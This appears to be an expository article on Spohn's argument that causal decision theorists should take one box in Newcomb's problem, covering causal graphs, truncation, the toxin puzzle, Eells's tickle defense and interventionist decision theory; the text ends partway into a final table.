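# Spohn's argument that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem

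## Newcomb's problem and the causal case for taking both boxes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about rational choice, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with a remarkable record of accuracy predicted the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

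| | Prediction: one-boxing | Prediction: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Wolfgang Spohn concluded in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box. This was surprising because the standard argument for taking both boxes relies on causal decision theory, and because Spohn had argued for two-boxing since 1976.

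Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what the agent expects them to cause. Its rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), goes back to a 1965 book by Richard Jeffrey and ranks acts by how good an outcome the agent expects given that she performs them. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states both rules as formulas. EDT picks the act *a* with the highest E(U | A = *a*), the average utility among cases in which *a* occurs. CDT picks the act with the highest E(U(*a*)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a*.

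Suppose the predictor is right 95 percent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, and let dollars stand for utility. Given that the agent takes one box, she can expect 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000. Given that she takes both, she can expect 0.05 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $51,000. EDT therefore favors taking one box, and would for any predictor more than 50.05 percent accurate.

Defenders of CDT accept these figures but deny that they should guide the choice. The million is already in the box or it is not, and in both cases the agent who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, borrows a phrase from Nancy Cartwright to say that one-boxing is good evidence of being rich but an ineffective strategy for getting rich. The same reasoning looks compelling in simpler cases. If smoking were harmless, and a gene caused both a liking for cigarettes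 and lung cancer, a person who gave up smoking would receive good news about her genes but would not change them.

### Causal graphs and screening off

Spohn uses causal graphs to state the case for two-boxing and, later, his case against it. A causal graph is a diagram of variables, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable is a question with a fixed list of possible answers, such as whether it rained here this morning. Causes precede their effects, so no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

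In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. Learning that it rained makes it more likely that the pavement is slippery. But someone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about its slipperiness from hearing that it rained. Wetness *screens off* rain from slipperiness, which means that the two are no longer correlated once we know whether the pavement is wet. A common cause can also screen off its effects from each other. If sprinklers run mostly in the dry summer, a running sprinkler is evidence against rain, but only for someone who does not know the season.

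The causal Markov condition turns this into a general rule. Once the direct causes of a variable are known, nothing else carries information about it except its own effects, near or remote. In symbols, for every variable A in the graph,

A ⊥ Nd(A) − Pa(A) | Pa(A).

Here Pa(A) is the set of A's parents (its direct causes), and Nd(A) is the set of all other variables that are not downstream of A. The symbol ⊥ means probabilistic independence, and whatever follows the bar is what the agent already knows. A companion condition, minimality, requires the parents to be the smallest set for which the independence holds, which rules out unnecessary arrows.

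For the pavement, the Markov condition lets one write the probability of any whole course of events as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents:

p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season) × p(wet | rain, sprinkler) × p(slippery | wet).

With four seasons and four yes-or-no variables, 17 numbers then specify the whole distribution, compared with 63 for an unstructured one. In a decision problem, the probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief, so the graph shows how she thinks the world works.

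### The standard graph

The usual causal diagram of Newcomb's problem has three variables: the act B (taking one box or two), the prediction P and the money M. Arrows run from B to M and from P to M, since the payoff depends on both. No arrow joins B and P, because the act comes too late to influence the prediction and the agent has no information about the prediction that could influence her act.

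In this standard graph, P has no parents and B is not a descendant of P. By the Markov condition, P and B are therefore independent, so the agent must assign the same probability q to the million whichever act she considers. One-boxing then has an expected value of 1,000,000q, and two-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the value of q, so the agent does not need to form an opinion about q.

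The order of events matters little, because the derivation uses only the missing arrow between B and P. Spohn remarks that placing the prediction in the past merely dramatizes the arrow's absence. The calculation also doesn't use the predictor's 95 percent record. On this view, the agent may accept the record as a fact about other people's games, but she may not use it to assign probabilities conditional on her own options. In a 1978 book, Spohn had gone further and dissolved the problem. Nozick had defined it by an event that the agent's acts do not influence but are probabilistically relevant to, and Spohn held that a correct decision model contains no such events.

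### Truncation

An observer who watched several hundred games would still find act and prediction closely correlated, and would look for an explanation in the players' past. The observer's graph would then contain arrows leading into B. The agent may leave these arrows out because of what Pearl calls truncation, which deletes every arrow leading into a variable that the agent sets herself.

The sprinkler shows what this does to the probabilities. A passer-by who sees it running has some reason to think that it is summer. A gardener who walks over and switches it on has none, because her hand has replaced the usual influence of the season. To get the gardener's probabilities one removes the arrow from season to sprinkler, strikes the factor p(sprinkler | season) from the product above, and sets the sprinkler to "on" in the factor for wetness. In general, if *h* is a course of action and *w*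 a course of everything else, the agent should use

p*ₕ*(*w*) = the product of p(*a* | parents of A), taken over all variables A other than the acts.

The probability p*ₕ*(*w*) differs from the ordinary conditional probability p(*w* | *h*), which would restore the correlations that truncation removes. The agent should choose the action *h* that maximizes the sum of u(*h*, *w*) × p*ₕ*(*w*) over all *w*, where u is the agent's utility. In Newcomb's problem, truncation removes all arrows into B and leaves the standard graph.

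Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour gave much the same treatment in 1994. Stern finds it attractive because it lets two-boxers keep the truism that people should choose what they expect to leave them better off. People who take one box end up richer on average, but a person who *intervenes* to take one box should not expect to. Stern also finds a gap in the argument. The Markov condition constrains objective chances, but an agent's beliefs can correlate things that she knows to be causally unconnected. Suppose that one of two forecasters is right, and she does not know which. The first puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai both at 0.8, and the second puts both at 0.4. If she trusts them equally, seeing rain in New Orleans should raise her confidence in bad air in Shanghai from 0.6 to about 0.67, because the rain is evidence that the first forecaster is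 right. Stern fills the gap by requiring that an agent who makes a genuine choice be certain of the chances of her own options.

Spohn uses the Markov condition, together with minimality, to define direct causal dependence, whereas many writers treat the condition as an assumption that usually holds of causes. Under his definition, an agent's causal graph must match her probabilities. The drawback is that "direct cause" then has a meaning only relative to the variables that someone has chosen to include.

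### Two principles about acts

Truncation rests on the principles that a decision model contains no probabilities for the agent's own acts and that acts have no causes within the model. Some causal decision theorists work differently. Allan Gibbard and William Harper calculate with probabilities of conditionals ("if I took one box, then..."), and Brian Skyrms adds explicit causal hypotheses. Spohn prefers to use only ordinary probabilities of ordinary propositions, and he regards the two principles as constitutive of any CDT that shares this preference.

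The first principle is much older than the argument for one-boxing. Spohn (1977) defended it in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* with two arguments. One is that an agent doesn't use probabilities for her own acts when she chooses. She compares her options by what she thinks would result from each and how much she would like the results, and she takes the option she likes best, regardless of how probable it was that she would take it. The other is that a decision model should contain only attitudes that an agent's choices and preferences can reveal, and these would not reveal her probabilities for her own acts.

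The other argument concerns the odds at which a person will bet, which ordinarily reveal her degrees of belief. Someone offered a bet that it will rain weighs the odds against her confidence that it will. But if she is offered a bet that she will raise her arm in the next minute, she considers only whether the prize is worth the effort. If it is, she accepts and raises her arm, and the size of her stake is irrelevant because she has no intention of losing it.

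People do say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter." Spohn reads this as a belief about future circumstances. On his reading, the speaker thinks it unlikely that the weather will be warm enough, that someone will offer them 1,000 marks to wear shorts, or that fashion will demand it. The remark is out of place once the speaker has to decide what to wear.

These arguments support the strong principle, that an agent has no beliefs about what she will do, less well than a weaker one, that any such beliefs are irrelevant to her decision. Someone may still have a belief that bets cannot measure, and an agent who has made up her mind normally expects to act accordingly. By 2012 Spohn had conceded this, writing that the agent has no such beliefs *or* none relevant to the decision. The weaker claim is enough to derive two-boxing, because the derivation only requires leaving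 beliefs about one's own act out of the calculation.

The ban reaches beyond the acts. Let H be an act and A an event whose probability depends on whether the agent does H. If the model contained an unconditional probability for A, anyone could work out the forbidden probability of H from it:

P(H) = [P(A) − P(A | not H)] / [P(A | H) − P(A | not H)].

If P(A | H) = 0.9, P(A | not H) = 0.3 and P(A) = 0.6, for example, then the act H must have probability 0.5. So if acts are to have no probabilities, events that depend on the act can be assigned probabilities only conditional on it. In Newcomb's problem, the money M is such an event. The prediction can be assigned a single probability q only because the standard graph makes it independent of the act. Jeffrey's theory explicitly assigns probabilities to acts, treating them like any other propositions, and Spohn rejected it on that ground in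 1977.

The second principle follows from the first. A variable can have parents only if the model contains probabilities for it conditional on those parents. A model with no probabilities for acts lacks these too, so no arrow can lead into an act. The model has a family of distributions over the other variables, one for each course of action, instead of a single distribution over everything. Given the Markov condition, anything a parentless act does not influence is also probabilistically independent of it, which is why the million had the same probability q under both options.

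### How Spohn changed his mind

Spohn developed this account in his 1976 Munich dissertation and held to it for more than two decades. The standing objection was that one-boxers tend to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. David Lewis took the title of a 1981 article from the taunt that goes with it: if you're so smart, "why ain'cha rich?" Lewis replied that the predictor rewards irrationality and that a rational agent can do nothing about it. Spohn once found this reply convincing, but by 2012 he called it "self-pitying" and thought that a conception of rationality must be a poor one if it leaves its followers complaining that irrationality is rewarded.

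A repeated version of the game strengthened Spohn's doubts. Suppose the agent plays once a day for a hundred days. On the last day, by the argument above, she takes both boxes. A predictor who understands her foresees this, so nothing she does on the 99th day can improve the last one. She therefore takes both on the 99th day too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. She ends with $100,000, while someone who always took one box would have ended with $100 million. Spohn found this absurd but thought the backward reasoning too strong to dismiss, so he looked for the mistake in the single game.

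Spohn's solution keeps both principles, in a qualified form, and adds the agent's decision to the graph as a variable separate from the act. He published the argument in 2003 in the journal *Homo Oeconomicus*, as one step in a longer attempt to show that cooperation can be rational in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. In April of that year, at a conference in Irvine, California, he also presented a first version of a paper devoted to Newcomb's problem and a related puzzle, which *Synthese* published online in 2011 and in print in 2012. In 2003 he claimed only that an agent may see her situation in the way that makes one-boxing rational, because too little is known about how the predictor works to say that she should. The title of the *Synthese* paper makes the stronger claim that causal decision theorists should one-box.

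## The decision as a cause of both the act and the prediction

The standard graph of Newcomb's problem has a variable for the agent's act but none for her decision. Decision theorists often call the act variable a "choice node" or "decision node," which Spohn thinks blurs an important distinction. Deciding to take a box is an event in the agent's mind that may happen moments or months before the act of reaching for it. Spohn gives the decision its own variable. Each of its values is a whole state of mind, a combination of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to do one thing or another. He calls a graph with such a variable *reflexive*, since the agent who uses it reflects on the causes of her own acts.

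In a reflexive graph, the decision causes the act and may have other effects too. For example, a person may decide in winter where to spend the summer, and in the meantime her face and gestures may reveal her plan. Spohn writes that his entire argument "stands and falls" with the possibility of such side effects. Few people would deny that decisions have them. As he understands it, Newcomb's problem is unusual because a side effect of the decision is worth far more than anything the act achieves.

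### The toxin puzzle

Spohn first applies the distinction to a puzzle that depends on when the agent decides. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers an agent a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She is paid in the morning if a brain scanner finds that she had the intention, so she doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money. The contract rules out tricks such as hypnosis, or hiring someone to kill her if she fails to drink. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers $10,000, the time for drinking is noon, and the illness lasts a few hours.

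The agent may find the money hard to get, because by noon the next day the scanner's result will be settled and drinking can then only make her ill. She foresees this at midnight, so it seems that she cannot sincerely intend to drink. She also cannot form the intention and plan to drop it later, because someone who plans to change her mind does not have the intention.

Without a variable for the decision, the graph has one arrow from drinking to how the agent feels and another from the scanner's reading to the reward. No arrow connects drinking with the reading, so the probability q of a positive reading is the same whether or not she drinks. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose avoiding the illness is worth $500 to her. Her expected value is then 10,000q − 500 if she drinks and 10,000q if she does not.

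Adding the decision changes this result only if the decision comes early enough. If the agent decides at noon, her decision causes her to drink or not but comes too late to affect the scanner's reading. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the reading and what she does at noon. Suppose the scanner identifies either decision correctly 95 percent of the time.

| When the agent decides | Value of deciding to drink | Value of deciding not to drink |
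|---|---|---|
| At noon, after the scan | 10,000q − 500 | 10,000q |
| Before midnight | 0.95 × 10,000 − 500 = $9,000 | 0.05 × 10,000 = $500 |

Both rows apply CDT in calculating a decision's value from its expected effects. When the decision is made early, those effects include the reward. At these stakes, deciding to drink is better if the scanner is more than 52.5 percent accurate. Wapner (2024), who replaces the scanner with an imperfect lie detector, puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70 to 80 percent. At 75 percent, deciding to drink would be worth $7,000 and deciding not to drink $2,500.

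The table omits the most attractive plan, worth $9,500, which is to decide before midnight to drink the toxin and then not drink it. Spohn rules this plan out because, on his account, an agent who has decided intends to keep to her decision until the time comes and refuses to reconsider it. He grants that people change their minds. A woman may sincerely promise to marry a man and two weeks later, just as sincerely, refuse. An observer can count two decisions, but the woman could not have expected the second while making the first, because then the first would not have been a decision. So an agent who really has decided to drink the toxin drinks it at noon.

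Kavka, by contrast, holds that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. The agent has excellent reasons to *intend* to drink but no reason to drink, so she cannot form the intention, just as she could not make herself believe something in order to be paid for believing it. He also rules out an appeal to past cases by supposing that the agent is the first to receive the offer, or that earlier winners drank less often than earlier losers. Such a record of winners and losers would count against Spohn's early graph, in which a decision to drink makes both the reward and the drinking more likely.

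Kavka could accept every figure in the table, since the figures only show which decision would leave the agent better off. He doubts whether an agent can reach a decision by considering what the decision itself will earn. Spohn chooses the early graph because the scientist asked for a decision before midnight, but that request doesn't show that a rational agent can comply. Mele (1992) took the difficulty seriously enough to devote much of an article to trying to construct an agent who could win the money.

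### Eells's graph

The standard graph of Newcomb's problem does not explain the predictor's success. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. By this principle, something earlier must influence both the act and the prediction.

Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), worked out this idea. An unknown factor X, perhaps some feature of the agent's mind that the predictor can detect, influences the prediction. It also influences the act, but only by way of the decision, because the agent's state of mind when she decides is the complete cause of what she does. The arrows in Eells's graph are

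X → P, X → B\*, B\* → B, B → M and P → M.

Eells believed that taking both boxes is correct. Other philosophers who agreed had concluded that EDT was wrong, but he wanted to keep EDT and show that it too leads to two-boxing when applied properly. As Huttegger explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), the key assumption is that X affects a rational person's act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows her own beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further information about X.

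Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in formulas. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Given T, the presence of X makes no further difference to what she does:

p(one box | T, X) = p(one box | T, not X).

Since she knows her own mind, T has probability 1 and can drop out:

p(one box | X) = p(one box | not X).

Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so her act is also no evidence about X:

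p(X | one box) = p(X | two boxes).

The prediction is connected to the act only through X, so her act is no evidence about the prediction either. If, knowing her own state of mind, she is 80 percent confident that the million is there, she should be 80 percent confident whichever act she considers. Under EDT, one-boxing then has an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $801,000.

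Philosophers call this the "tickle" or "metatickle" defense of EDT, after a felt sign that informs the agent of the hidden cause before she acts. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) objects that a common cause could influence which decision rule people follow without affecting their beliefs and desires. Two people with the same beliefs and desires might then choose differently because one reasons causally and the other evidentially, and each person's choice would still give them evidence about the cause. Eells had denied that a common cause could affect a *rational* person's decision rule. Neal replies that people who try hard to be rational have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so at least some of them must be following the wrong rule.

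Neal's reply is convincing against an argument that relies only on beliefs and desires. One could add the agent's intention to what she knows, as Spohn does with his decision variable, but she learns her intention only when she finishes choosing. Huttegger finds a related gap in Eells's basic argument, which does not make clear whether the beliefs and desires in T are those the agent starts with or those she arrives at by deliberating.

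This dispute makes little difference to causal decision theorists. They can truncate the graph at the decision, which deletes the arrow from X. No path of arrows then leads from the decision to the prediction, so two-boxing is the better choice, as it is in the standard graph. Eells needed the agent's self-knowledge to get the same answer from EDT. Spohn agrees that two-boxing is the only rational choice if Eells's graph is right, and he regards that graph as a fuller version of the standard one.

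### Spohn's graph

Spohn removes X and makes the decision itself the common cause. He calls this suggestion "shamefully simple." The arrows are now

B\* → B, B\* → P, B → M and P → M.

Like the scanner in the toxin puzzle, the predictor responds to the agent's decision. No arrow runs backward in time as long as the agent decides before the predictor makes the prediction. The graph also satisfies Reichenbach's principle without an unknown factor.

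Spohn considers it obvious that one-boxing is rational in this graph and offers no calculation, but one is easy to supply. Suppose that the agent does what she has decided to do, and that the predictor detects her decision with probability r whichever way she decides. The expected values are:

- **deciding to take one box:** 1,000,000r
- **deciding to take both boxes:** 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000

At r = 0.9, the decision to take one box is worth $900,000 and the decision to take both is worth $101,000. Deciding to take one box is better whenever 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005.

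Huttegger gets the same two amounts, $900,000 and $101,000, by applying EDT to a predictor who is right nine times out of ten. But the 0.9 means something different in each calculation. In EDT's, it is the probability of a one-box prediction *given* that the agent takes one box, whatever the reason for the correlation. In the calculation for Spohn's graph, it is the probability that her decision will *cause* a matching prediction. CDT can use this probability because the prediction is an effect of the decision she is evaluating.

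Taking both boxes still yields $1,000 more than taking one if the agent compares the acts with the prediction held fixed. If she could decide on one box and then take both, she could expect $901,000 at r = 0.9. Spohn's graph rules this out, for the same reason that the agent in the toxin puzzle cannot decide to drink while planning not to. In the graph, the agent's act follows her decision, and she cannot hold the prediction fixed when she compares decisions because it depends on them.

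The agent's self-knowledge alone does not distinguish the two graphs. In Spohn's graph, too, someone who already knows her decision learns nothing more about the prediction from seeing her act. If she took her decision as given and compared only the acts, she would prefer both boxes. Spohn's conclusion therefore requires her to evaluate the decision together with its effects. In the reduced graph, which omits the decision, an arrow from act to prediction represents the connection between these two effects but does not mean that the act causes the prediction.

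The predictor's 90 percent record is compatible with either graph. Neal describes a realistic predictor who uses ordinary biographical information and crude brain measurements to sort people into categories, then predicts that each person will do what most people in their category do. Neal is nearly certain that such a predictor could be right substantially more than 50.05 percent of the time. But the prediction would be the same however a particular person decided, so this case fits Eells's graph, and Neal recommends taking both boxes. An agent can use r as Spohn's graph requires only if she believes that the predictor responds to her decision and not just to the kind of person she is.

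### Three stories about smoking

Spohn uses three stories about smoking to show which correlations he thinks should influence a choice. In the true story, smoking causes lung cancer. In the second, a familiar fiction, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Spohn adds a third, in which smoking is again harmless but the desire to smoke causes cancer independently of smoking.

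| What causes the cancer | Matching graph of Newcomb's problem | Spohn's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Neither | Do not smoke |
| A gene that also causes the desire to smoke | Eells's graph | Smoke if you want to |
| The desire to smoke | Spohn's graph | Do not have the desire, and so do not smoke |

Suppose that in each story 20 percent of smokers and 2 percent of non-smokers get lung cancer. According to the simplest form of EDT, a person who cares much more about avoiding cancer than about the pleasure of smoking should then abstain in every story. Spohn, like other causal decision theorists, disagrees about the story with the gene. He thinks a correlation between an act and some other event should affect the agent's choice only when the agent's own decision, or the state of mind behind it, causes both.

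Spohn says he remains a causal decision theorist because of this restriction. All the arrows in his reflexive graphs stand for ordinary causation, and he rejects the general rule that evidence about the world should guide choice even when the act does not affect it. He also points out that two-boxing cannot define CDT, since Eells defended both EDT and two-boxing.

Eells's version of EDT would give the same answer as Spohn in the gene case, because a person who notices her desire to smoke learns nothing more about her genes by lighting a cigarette. The two approaches differ when the desire itself is harmful. By Eells's reasoning, a person who knows she has the desire already knows her risk, so smoking gives her no further evidence of harm and she may as well smoke. Spohn replies that a rational person who understood the danger would not have the desire.

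That reply relies on a demanding view of rationality. People usually cannot stop wanting cigarettes just because they learn that the desire is dangerous, and someone who still has the desire would give up a pleasure by abstaining without lowering the risk. Deciding to take one box is more plausibly under the agent's control than a craving is. But Spohn's decision variable includes desires and beliefs as well as the intention they lead to, and his argument requires that the agent can settle that whole state of mind in light of its effects. Kavka's doubt about the toxin applies here too, since he held that even an intention does not simply respond to the rewards for having it.

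## How the model with a decision node yields an ordinary decision model

An arrow from act to prediction looks like backward causation, so Spohn has to explain how a causal decision theorist's model can come to include one. He does this with a procedure that turns a graph containing the agent's decision into an ordinary model for choosing among acts. One detail of the procedure determines whether taking one box or two is better in the resulting model.

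### Two kinds of decision model

The ordinary model, which Spohn calls a *basic decision model*, consists of a utility function, a causal graph in which no arrow leads into an act, and, for each course of action, a probability distribution over all the other variables. A *reflexive decision model* also contains decision variables. Each act has exactly one parent, a decision, and each decision causes at least one act and may have other effects. A single probability distribution covers all the variables, so the agent has beliefs about what she will decide and do.

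Spohn has two reasons for allowing these beliefs after banning them from basic models. First, agents plan ahead by making later acts depend on what they learn. A man who has lost his glasses would do best to search whichever room they are in, but he can't follow this plan because he doesn't know where they are. People can make their acts depend only on what they know when they act, and according to Spohn, the one thing they always know is their own state of mind. Workable plans therefore make acts depend on decisions. Second, people predict their own behavior much as they predict other people's. Someone can be sure that she will brush her teeth tonight, and if brushing is under her rational control, her prediction rests on a prediction of what she will decide.

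Two conditions connect the reflexive model to a basic one. Spohn takes the first, SK (for self-knowledge), from Eells. If δ₀ is the agent's present decision situation, she is certain that she is in it:

p(δ₀) = 1.

The reflexive model as a whole and δ₀ both represent the agent's present situation, even though δ₀ is only one value of one variable in that model. Spohn's second condition, TR (for truncated reduction), explains how this is possible. It identifies δ₀ with the smaller model obtained by removing the first decision variable and then truncating the graph at the acts which that decision settles. Newcomb's problem involves only one decision, so this smaller model is a basic decision model, and the agent chooses the act that is best according to it.

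### Removing the decision

Spohn had worked out a general rule for removing a variable C from a causal graph in his 2003 article. All arrows that do not involve C stay. The rule then adds arrows to preserve the dependencies that C produced:

- **Chain:** if A → C → B, add an arrow from A to B.
- **Common cause:** if A ← C → B, add an arrow between A and B that runs from the earlier variable to the later one.

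In the pavement example, removing wetness creates direct arrows from rain and the sprinkler to slipperiness. Removing the season creates an arrow between rain and the sprinkler, although neither affects the other. In a rarer case, a neighbor of a common-cause pattern also gains an arrow, but this does not occur in Newcomb's problem.

Spohn proved that the reduced graph contains every arrow the remaining probabilities require, and no unnecessary ones unless some dependencies happen to cancel out. He also applies the theorem in reverse, arguing that because everyone's picture of the world leaves things out, an arrow in a small graph may represent a chain or a hidden common cause in a larger one.

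In Spohn's graph the decision comes first, then the prediction, then the act. To see what removing the decision does, set SK aside for a moment and suppose that the agent is equally likely to decide either way, always does what she has decided, and faces a predictor who detects either decision with probability 0.9. Without the decision variable, four combinations of act and prediction remain. The two in which they match have probability 0.45 each, and the two in which they differ have probability 0.05 each. One can write these probabilities as a product in two ways:

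p(P) × p(B | P) or p(B) × p(P | B).

The first product corresponds to an arrow from P to B, and the second to an arrow from B to P. Both products give the same four numbers, but truncating at the act removes a different factor from each.

Under the ordinary rule, the arrow follows time and runs from P to B. Truncation then deletes that arrow, along with the factor p(B | P). This leaves p(P), which is 0.5 whichever act the agent considers. The result is the standard graph, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

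Spohn therefore changes the rule for common causes. When the variable to be removed is the agent's present decision, every new arrow between an act and another effect of the decision must start at the act, even if it runs backward in time. The new arrow now runs from B to P. Truncation deletes only arrows that lead into acts, so this one remains, and the agent uses p(P | B).

| Rule for the common cause | New arrow | After truncation | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
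|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | P → B | No arrow between B and P | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Spohn's modification | B → P | B → P | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The case for the act of one-boxing thus depends entirely on the modification. Neither the probabilities nor causation determines which way the arrow should point. Both directions fit the probabilities equally well. As for causation, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw an arrow from act to prediction in a purely probabilistic graph of the problem and remark that an arrow the other way would not be causal either.

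### Spohn's defense of the modification

Spohn argues that the timing of the prediction should make no difference. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain on Monday, just after she decides, and she takes one box or both on Tuesday but may not open them until Thursday. The predictor could study the scan and fill the opaque box accordingly on either Monday night or Wednesday. In both cases her decision influences the prediction and her act does not. Yet the ordinary rule, followed by truncation, would favor two-boxing if the predictor studied the scan on Monday and one-boxing if he waited until Wednesday. Two-boxers should find this as odd as Spohn does, because they too regard the date as inessential.

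A two-boxer could remove the oddity in the opposite way, by deleting the arrow in both cases. This only requires truncating *before* removing the decision. Cutting the arrow from decision to act leaves the prediction as the decision's only effect. Removing the decision then adds no arrow, and two-boxing is better whenever the predictor studies the scan. MacDermott and colleagues apply CDT in much this way. They intervene on the act in a graph that still contains its source in the agent. This cuts the link between the act and its source, so the act carries no information about the prediction.

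Spohn's other requirement would rule out this procedure. He wants the truncated graph to retain the information that act and prediction have a common cause, which only an arrow starting at the act can do. But he doesn't want to retain such information in every case. Applying his modified rule to Eells's graph removes the decision and adds an arrow from the unknown factor X to the act. Truncation then deletes that arrow, and with it the correlation that X produced between act and prediction. Spohn welcomes this result, since it is why he would let a person with the smoking gene smoke.

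The decision must differ from X in that the agent makes it. Spohn holds that the reflexive and basic models represent the same choice. If so, taking one box in the basic model should have the same value as deciding to take one box in the reflexive model, and the modified rule makes these values equal. Someone who thinks the act remains a separate object of choice has no reason to want them to be equal. The modification therefore extends a conclusion about decisions to acts, but it gives no independent reason to evaluate decisions.

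The ordinary rule also raises a difficulty one step earlier. Suppose that Eells's graph is correct, that the agent happens to decide before the predictor makes the prediction, and that she has overlooked X. The rule for common causes then adds an arrow from her decision to the prediction, which gives exactly Spohn's graph. All her probabilities could be right even though her decision did not influence the prediction, so she needs a further reason to read the arrow as causal.

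### What the agent knows about her decision

SK creates a further problem for one-boxing. In Spohn's graph, as in Eells's, the decision screens off the act from the prediction, and SK makes the agent certain of her decision. Eells's argument for two-boxing therefore seems to work just as well when the decision itself is the common cause.

Spohn does not raise this objection to his graph, but his construction contains an answer. When he derives the basic model, he drops p(δ₀) = 1 and everything that follows from it, including the probabilities of the acts, because he thinks the basic model should contain only what determines the best act. The agent's belief that she is in δ₀ is a by-product of being in it and contributes nothing to her choice. This extends his earlier argument that acts should not be assigned probabilities, because an agent still deciding what to do cannot use her decision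 as a premise.

The answer is persuasive for the agent's intention, which she does not know until she has formed it. It is less persuasive for her beliefs and desires, which are also part of δ₀ but which she may know from the start. If the predictor responded only to those, she could take them into account before choosing, and Eells's argument would be persuasive again. Spohn's procedure works best for a predictor who detects the intention.

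### Whether the result is still causal decision theory

Spohn claims to have kept the core of CDT in the basic model as well as the reflexive one. The basic model assigns no probabilities to the act and has no arrows leading into the act, so it satisfies both principles he regards as constitutive of CDT. The agent then maximizes expected utility by the usual formula.

Spohn also says that causal decision theorists commonly aim to represent a problem so that whatever the act does not influence is probabilistically independent of it. The basic model achieves this only formally. In that model the prediction depends on the act, and it counts as downstream of the act only because of an arrow that Spohn himself says is not causal. The reflexive model achieves the aim for *decisions*, because everything in it that depends on the decision is an effect of the decision. Spohn's theory is therefore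 causal about decisions, but it can be called causal about acts only if the decision and the act are treated as one choice.

The interventionist version of CDT brings out what is at issue. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, trace much of the dispute between CDT and EDT to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. As Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes them, the two camps share their normative principles and disagree about whether "an intervention occurs" when someone decides. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, writes the shared rule as

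value of deciding on x = the sum of P(y | decide(x)) × V(decide(x), y) over all states y,

where V is the value of the outcome.

Stern defends two-boxing by combining this rule with the view that deciding is an intervention. The rule is also compatible with Spohn's conclusion, because in Spohn's graph the answer depends on whether the agent intervenes on the act or on the decision. Intervening on the act cuts it off from the decision and favors taking two boxes, while intervening on the decision also changes the prediction and favors taking one. Stern arrives at two-boxing because, in the usual story, the predictor has finished before the agent chooses.

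The interventionist defense of two-boxing also has a problem. An agent who knows the predictor's record has no reason to think she is an exception to it, so she should be confident that she is *not* intervening. Stern's two-boxer accepts this but replies that norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices, and that only interventions are genuine choices. On this view, she should plan for the unlikely case in which she is intervening.

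Stern requires the agent to be certain of the chances of her own options. Her choice then gives her no evidence about which hypothesis about the world's other chances is correct, which rules out the kind of correlation that the two weather forecasters produced. But this certainty does not help when an agent has foreknowledge. For example, an oracle might tell a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies have a better prognosis if the cause is their mother's smoking than if it is a genetic condition. If the woman took up smoking, that would be good news about the baby's genes, although smoking could not change them.

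To deal with such cases, Stern considers a stronger constraint, that a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. With two options, each must have a chance of 0.5, so if foreknowledge raised the chance of smoking above that, the choice would no longer be genuine. Stern therefore has the woman reason as if something outside her control had caused the low birth weight, which removes the apparent reason to smoke. The constraint is demanding, because upbringing and personality often incline people toward one option before they choose. Stern acknowledges that someone who rejects such constraints may have the beginnings of a new argument against CDT's usual recommendations.

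Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, doubts that agents can always intervene on their acts in the technical sense. If earlier causes fully determine the choice and the predictor errs only by misreading those causes, nothing independent of them sets the act. And if random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes made her take one box, the fluctuations would count as interventions, but she would not control them. This objection helps Spohn, because in his graph the decision is the act's only parent, and an agent would hardly have chosen a hand movement that occurred independently of any decision.

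A two-boxer can try to do without interventions. Schwarz suggested treating "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as separate causal hypotheses and calculating the value of each act under both. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more under either hypothesis. In *IDT again*, Schwarz reports that Stern convinced him in conversation that dropping interventions is not so easy.

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by which variable the agent evaluates and whether she conditions on it or sets it. Their graph of Newcomb's problem includes the agent's *decision rule*, which determines how she responds to whatever she observes. The rule influences both her act and the prediction.

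| What the agent does in the calculation | Decision theory | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
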